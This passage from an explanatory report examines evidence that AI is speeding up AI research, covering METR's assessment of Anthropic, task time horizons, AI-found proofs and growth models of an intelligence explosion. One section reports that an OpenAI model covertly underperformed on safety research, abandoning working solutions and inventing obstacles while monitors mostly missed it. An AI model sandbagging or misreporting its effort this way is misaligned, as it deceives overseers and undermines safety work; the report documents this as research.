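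In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that they also fit quite well with a one-off jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Only faster growth keeps adding to the lead, so a planner who confused it with the jump would misjudge next year's models, although the underlying pace has risen even in dprkay's version.

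Outsiders with access only to released models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz concedes that, from those models' scores alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress stayed the same. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released, and the recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

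METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase and other changes for 0.2. Without AI's additional help, the pace would have been 1.2, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This estimate is rougher than the measurement of pace because nobody can run the same company for a year without AI and compare the results.

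#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers speed up.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including the 80%, and METR says that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. There are some reasons to trust METR. It disclosed the redactions, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict then reviewed the member's work. The result was also higher than some informed outsiders had predicted. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a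 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

There are also reasons for caution. METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could put future access at risk. Anthropic withdrew one planned part of the study before METR had reached any conclusion about it. That part would have checked how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. Models also already get almost everything right on many of the benchmarks, so further gains are hard to measure.

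### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

If training compute grows at rate c and better methods increase its effect at rate a, overall progress is c + a. To double overall progress while c stays the same, a has to rise to 2(c + a) − c, or 2a + c. If compute and methods contributed equally at first, methods must now improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two thirds of the total, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for further uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.

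Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so speeding it up by two to three times with the same compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

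The tenfold figure depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to experimental compute. If labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold increase in the rate of discovery takes 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3 times. The match with what staff report is only weak support, since such reports tend to be too high.

A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because the boost from AI could level off. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the details behind that finding are redacted, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

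### How close Anthropic is to its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when overall progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also saw a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two and, in the company's view, more likely to be too high than too low, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's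 leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who had METR's later figures, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its November securities filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

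The disagreement is partly about measurement. A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2.0. The tests that might have settled the matter are also becoming less informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low" with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy.

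### How long a task AI can complete

Time horizons measure what models can do, rather than how companies use them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed.
2. Each model attempts every task six times.
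3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is where that chance is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

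The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown quickly. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, the best Claude model could complete tasks that take people an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. METR estimated the figure for Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but could not reliably measure beyond 16 hours with the tasks it had.

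*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

#### What the numbers leave out

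METR compares a model with someone new to the project, such as a contractor, because neither has any background knowledge of it. An experienced employee would finish the same task sooner. METR's original tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, but real work often depends on earlier conversations and other people. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

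Estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon might be 7 hours or 37 hours.

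Doublings of AI time horizons also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easy stretch mainly before 2025. Doublings have not slowed since then, so the models' underlying ability may have been improving faster than the early part of the trend suggests.

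The largest gap is between benchmark tasks and work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares new data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI with the horizons other analysts estimated from models' scores on the capability index. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an estimated horizon of 100 hours would manage about three hours of real work at OpenAI. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

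Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of project a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence against METR's assessment, because that assessment measured a change of pace at one company and did not rely on converting index scores into hours.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematical results from 2026 show what AI can do when its work is easy to check. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's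 community certified it the day after its release.

OpenAI's results are better evidence about typical performance because the company tried so many problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that an unreleased model worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. A 91% failure rate might mean a wasted career for a human mathematician, but a company needs only a few successes if it can try thousands of problems at once and check the answers with little effort.

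Some of these proofs contain new ideas. OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). This makes it difficult to argue that AI can only recombine what people have already found.

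AI research resembles mathematics in some respects. A computer can quickly check whether new code trains a small model faster, so AI can try many variants and keep the best. But other questions take months and a lot of compute to answer, and small experiments can badly understate the value of a discovery like the transformer. Another difference is that people had already chosen the mathematics problems and knew what would count as a solution.

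### From running experiments to choosing them

How well AI does in research depends largely on how much of the problem somebody else has already defined.

AI is strongest at research tasks where the goal and the test are both fixed. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training would not speed up by 52 times, but the comparison between models and people is fair. AI can also largely reproduce published work. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a paper's results using its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near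 the maximum 15 months later.

AI can also design the experiments once people have set the problem. In an Anthropic project from April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. They proposed and tested every hypothesis. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

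Choosing the next step in an open-ended investigation is harder. Anthropic asked various models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

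Another copy of Claude judged both comparisons, which is a weakness. Epoch AI tested recent models on its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. The low score in the second comparison suggests that Claude does not always favour a model's answer, but a smaller bias could still have inflated the 64%.

Models do worst when they have to decide what is worth doing. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of METR's own job, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

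In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

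Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in Epoch AI's grading of practical work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. METR's estimate of 1.9 is based on Anthropic's version of that index, so a faster rise in the score may not mean an equally fast rise in useful research ability. The index could overstate or understate that rise, since Claude did better than its score suggested.

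### A model that did worse on safety research

OpenAI has found a different limit on automation, in which a model appears to hold back. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks that the company described as safety research, and about 16% on similar tasks described as research to make models more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing less. OpenAI's staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

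The lower scores were associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. GPT-6 Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

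This evidence comes from one model from one company, and the effect on real projects is unknown. If the behavior were common, automation would speed up work on more capable models more than work on controlling them. It would also make AI's share of research a poor guide to how much good research gets done, because someone would have to check whether the model had really tried.

### How much the remaining human work matters

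People at AI companies still choose which problems to work on, which results to believe and when to abandon a line of research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The second premise is therefore not yet true in its strong form, in which AI takes over most or all of the research.

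Anthropic argues that AI's lack of judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that kind of work. Models might also learn judgement in time, as they have learned other skills.

METR's assessment gives this argument some support, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people still made the main decisions. It does not show that models could make those decisions themselves, and tests by METR and Epoch AI suggest that the publicly available ones could not. But even without further automation, a company that kept up the doubled pace until the end of 2031 would make about as much progress in five years as it would have made in ten at its earlier pace.

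## How the feedback loop works in mathematical models

Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and it could now keep rising, level off or fall back. The outcome depends on whether the third premise holds, that each improvement adds enough research capacity to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. Most of the recent mathematical work on intelligence explosions starts from a standard equation in economics that compares these two effects.

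### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI, Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is software quality. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so A doubles when the same result takes half the compute.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
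- E is effective research labour, which includes both people and AI systems that do research.
- λ (lambda) describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the faster they get harder.

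Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Keeping the growth rate steady requires a growing workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

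### Where the threshold comes from

With AI, better software can itself enlarge the workforce. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling a model's efficiency lets the company run twice as many copies, so E doubles along with A. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant.

Some improvements make models more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that E rises in proportion to A here too, but they call the assumption potentially questionable because nobody knows how many average researchers one better researcher is worth.

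Replacing E with kA in the growth equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so growth accelerates when r is above 1.

If β = 1, then when A doubles, the next percentage gain becomes twice as hard, but the company also has twice as many AI researchers. With λ = 1, they do twice as much research, and the pace of progress stays the same. With λ = 1.2, they do 2.3 times as much, and the pace rises by 15%. With λ = 0.8, they do 1.7 times as much, and the pace falls by 13%.

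This threshold applies only once AI does all the research, and the equation leaves out shortages of compute or data. An r above 1 therefore does not mean that AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

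Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements are reducing the compute needed for training. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Their sum of nine doublings is about 17 months, and an exact solution of the equation gives 17.1. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

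Most of the acceleration comes late. After 12 months, the growth rate is about 2.7 times its starting level, and A has doubled 3.7 times, compared with 2.7 times if the doubling time had stayed constant. A reaches infinity after 19 months, less than two months after the growth rate reaches ten times its starting level. A government that waited for a clear tenfold acceleration before acting would have much less time to prepare than one that acted in the first year, when the figures looked less alarming.

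The result is sensitive to the inputs. If T is the length of the first doubling, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after T × 0.9 / (1 − 2^(β−λ)). The table applies this formula to the original example and five variations.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Length of each later doubling, compared with the last | Time to a tenfold pace | Rise in A by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
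| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 91% | 44 months | 15 million-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 4.5 months | 89% | 37 months | 1 million-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 9 months | 76% | 34 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 4.5 months | 119% | Never | Not applicable |

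The first three rows have the same r but very different timelines, because r determines whether progress accelerates and λ − β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, but Ord gives 1 as the upper limit in Jones's model, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The 23-month figure in the second row may therefore be a better starting point than 17 months.

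The fifth row uses a first doubling of nine months, which corresponds to the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress discussed earlier (2.5-fold a year). This doubles the whole timeline.

In the last row, r is 0.8 and the doublings take 4.5, 5.4, 6.4 and 7.6 months. After about two years, the growth rate has halved but A has risen 16-fold, so a loop that fades can still produce much better AI.

Physical limits could end the acceleration before it reaches a tenfold pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation (a million-fold to ten thousand trillion-fold). Forethought equates this to 6 to 16 years of recent progress. The 370-fold rise in the original example is well below the lower end of that range, but the 15 million-fold rise in the third row exceeds it, so it may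 not be possible.

#### The missing jump in the workforce

Full automation might also suddenly increase the workforce, which the worked example leaves out because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues get their figure of at least millions of AI researchers by dividing the roughly 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 that a model uses to do a researcher's day of work. The result is about 20 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

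A λ estimated from past research probably does not hold for very large increases in the workforce. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, the growth equation with a λ of 1.40 would multiply its pace of research by 10,000^1.4, or about 400,000. No company could run enough experiments to progress that fast, and many research problems have to be solved in order. The equation may still be useful for small changes in the workforce.

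Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes growth models more generally for assuming a constant λ, which implies that going from one billion researchers to two billion speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 2,000. But extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results. If λ falls as the workforce grows, r falls with it, and an acceleration could end well before efficiency reaches any physical limit. Epoch AI still expects that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

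### Estimating r from past research

Nobody can measure r directly, because no company has yet automated all its research. Analysts instead estimate it from periods when people did the research.

The simplest way to estimate r is to compare the growth rates of efficiency and research labour. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the benefit of extra researchers must have just offset the greater difficulty of finding new ideas. λ times the growth rate of labour then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β, or r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of labour. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. If the number of researchers also triples, r is 1.

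Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1. The values of λ and β in the worked example are averages across the three fields.

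Different values of r within these intervals imply very different outcomes. At r = 0.38 with λ = 1, the first three doublings would take 4.5, 14 and 43 months, and progress would soon be very slow. At the highest central estimate, 1.9, with the same λ, progress would be ten times as fast after about 14 months. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

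There are several reasons why the estimates could be wrong, most of which Chan and colleagues discuss.

Compute grew rapidly during the same period, so an analyst who credits all the progress to researchers will overestimate r if larger computers made some of it possible. The transformer, for example, has only a small advantage at low levels of compute. If a company's stock of chips stopped growing, its returns to research could be lower than those estimated from historical data.

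The count of researchers is also rough. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed. If the number of uncounted researchers grew faster than the number of counted ones, total labour grew faster than the data show, and the estimate of r is too high. If it grew more slowly, the estimate is too low.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning or better software for tool use. The mathematical model also leaves out some effects of intelligence. Many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so a more capable AI could add much more to research than its efficiency implies.

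Another problem is that existing estimates of the returns to research use the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI systems a company can employ as researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows whether research has had the same returns for training and for running models.

The central estimates are some evidence that fully automated research would accelerate, but the biases are too large, and their direction too uncertain, for a planner to treat r > 1 as established. Better data from inside the companies could narrow the range. An estimate would need separate figures for spending on people, experiments and AI researchers, which companies do not publish.

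### Faster-than-exponential growth without an infinite endpoint

Whenever r is above 1, the standard equation produces a curve with a vertical asymptote, meaning that it reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord calls such growth singular. He questions this feature of the equation too, and shows that progress can accelerate indefinitely without an asymptote.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. Both are about 1.39 in the worked example, but only because β is close to 1. In the second row of the table, λ/β is still 1.39 but Ord's r is 1.28. Under either definition, progress accelerates when r is above 1, but a reader who puts one r into the formula meant for the other will get the wrong timeline.

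Ord's simplest example replaces the power of A with a logarithm:

dA/dt = A × log(A)

The growth rate is now log(A), which keeps rising as A rises, but slowly. Over equal periods of time, A might go from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, squaring at each step. This is faster than any exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Doublings that take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months follow roughly this pattern.

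Such an equation could describe real research if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number of researchers, A, grows, because they can use each other's results. If individual productivity rises with the logarithm of A, their combined output is proportional to A × log(A). Ord admits that this is a narrow case, since even modest diminishing returns would remove the effect. He gets a more general result by considering how long each turn of the loop takes.

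#### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a model became slightly better at every instant and immediately used the gain. In practice, somebody has to develop an improvement, train or modify a model, and start using that model. The time this takes is called the generation time.

If the generation time is fixed, A cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however large the gains are. Only a finite number of generations fits into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. For example, if A starts at 10 and is squared every year, it reaches 10^16 after four years, which is huge but still finite.

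Ord proves that A has an asymptote, reaching infinity on a finite date, only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit over the sequence of generations. To meet the first condition, generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Generations that keep halving in length do, but generations of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on, do not, because their total length is infinite. The size of each gain in A matters little, since even gains that shrink as 1/n, where n is the generation number, add up to infinity.

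Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for pretraining, to decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

He describes the likely course of an intelligence explosion in phases. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles at a new, much higher exponential rate, provided each generation still improves A by the same proportion. Eventually the room for improvement runs out and A levels off.

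A minimum generation time would change the worked example considerably. If every improvement needed a new three-month training run, keeping up a tenfold pace (a doubling every 0.45 months) would require 6.7 doublings per generation, so each model would have to make its successor about 100 times as efficient. Shorter training runs, or improvements to an existing model, would lower that requirement.

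The absence of an asymptote is only somewhat reassuring. If AI sped up research tenfold and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Ord also notes that many recent models based on Jones's equation measure efficiency, so they describe growth in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

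#### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Ord shows that planners cannot detect an explosion just by checking whether growth rates are rising. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, A would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. A brief acceleration also cannot show what will happen at much higher levels of A, where returns may differ.

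Another difficulty is that the same AI progress can correctly be described as steady on one scale and accelerating on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their strength measured by the odds of winning has grown exponentially.

Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A model's time horizon, for example, would be infinite if the model completed every kind of task in the test with perfect reliability, however long the task was. The model could still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Ord does not estimate how close today's systems are to an intelligence explosion, and his analysis suggests that no single growth rate would be enough to estimate this.

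### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold r > 1 applies to full automation, but today people and AI share the work. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that applies at any stage. They trace one turn of the loop and multiply the strength of its three links:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort increases.
2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
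3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency improves.

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the product of the elasticities is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows down unless people, compute or other inputs keep growing. A company could get a very large productivity gain from AI and still be below the threshold.

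Cunningham and colleagues set the first link at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They base the third on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The strength of the second link is almost unknown, so they calculate how strong it would have to be for progress to become self-reinforcing. If the first link is 1, a doubling of efficiency has to produce at least a doubling of research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more research productivity per index point.

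They estimate the current figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. This puts the feedback at roughly three fifths of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold productivity gain over the same 16 points.

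#### How much the 9% could change

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average for the period. The staff survey probably overstated the gain, and it measured the output of people, who are only one input to research. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is about 4% per point. With the same adjustment, the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have since reported informally amounts to about 3.5 times the research effort, well below ninefold.

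However, the average may understate the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold could also be about 11% instead of 15%, if returns to research were 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example.

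Cunningham and colleagues suggest a different calculation, based on spending. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. Older estimates imply that a one-point gain on the index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old model. At 35%, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 16% even the entire budget would fall just short.

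No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth would strengthen the loop quickly, but without the starting figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much further the proportion can rise.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is good evidence that a fourfold productivity gain can be too small to reach the threshold, but weak evidence about how far below it companies are now. Chan and colleagues conclude from the calculation that companies have not reached the threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it.

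#### Temporary and narrow accelerations

Crossing the threshold could still produce only a short explosion. Cunningham and colleagues consider a company whose training process has two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, reducing one part's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. A similar stall occurs when something approaches a natural maximum. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

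The acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. AI needs to be good at improving algorithms to drive the loop, but it does not need to be good at most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in tasks that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. Economic statistics might then change little while AI research became much faster. Narrow progress could also spread to other abilities, for example if an AI system looking for better benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

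### Adding chips and the wider economy

The models described so far hold the supply of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows research in one sector to help research in others, and higher economic output to fund more research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

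Suppose, in a simplified case, that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power. Ignoring delays and costs, progress accelerates if the two sectors' returns to research add up to more than 1. With returns of 0.8 for software and 0.4 for chips, neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, but progress speeds up because the total is 1.2. An r below 1 for software would therefore not rule out an AI-driven acceleration, although a combined loop would be delayed by the need to build factories and data centres.

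Hardware research could have a large effect because its returns have historically diminished much less than those in other sectors. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of their work, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements informed by related mathematical work and assume that AI has already automated the research. The slower loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration, so even if software alone doesn't cause an explosion, planners could still face a slower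 one later.

#### A surprisingly low threshold

Davidson and colleagues find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, while automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Going from 8% to 13% has such a large effect because each newly automated task strengthens several feedback loops at once.

The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. If they do, adding more AI workers has less and less effect, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but they cannot say whether it will.

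The 13% threshold covers every sector of the economy, so it is not comparable with the 26% of research that Claude does at Anthropic under high-level supervision. Davidson and colleagues do not measure how close the economy is to the threshold, but the available evidence suggests it is not close. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three.

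Davidson and colleagues note that if the feedback loops were only just strong enough to cross the threshold, output could still take many decades to approach infinity. The timeline is much shorter if AI fully automates software research. In one of their simulations, which combines this with 5% automation in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years.

That simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, and its six years begin only when AI has fully automated software research. If this happened in mid-2028, the six years would end in mid-2034. The infinite endpoint could therefore come after 2031 even if the acceleration toward it began well before then.

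## What could stop or slow the feedback loop

The fourth premise is that no bottleneck stops the loop early. Shortages of compute, tasks that only people can do, and work that takes a fixed amount of time could each prevent an acceleration, or could stop it only after AI had become far more capable. If they stopped it late, a government that had planned for slow progress would still be unprepared.

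### Research compute

If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might end up waiting for experiments to finish. They might instead design better experiments and learn more from each one.

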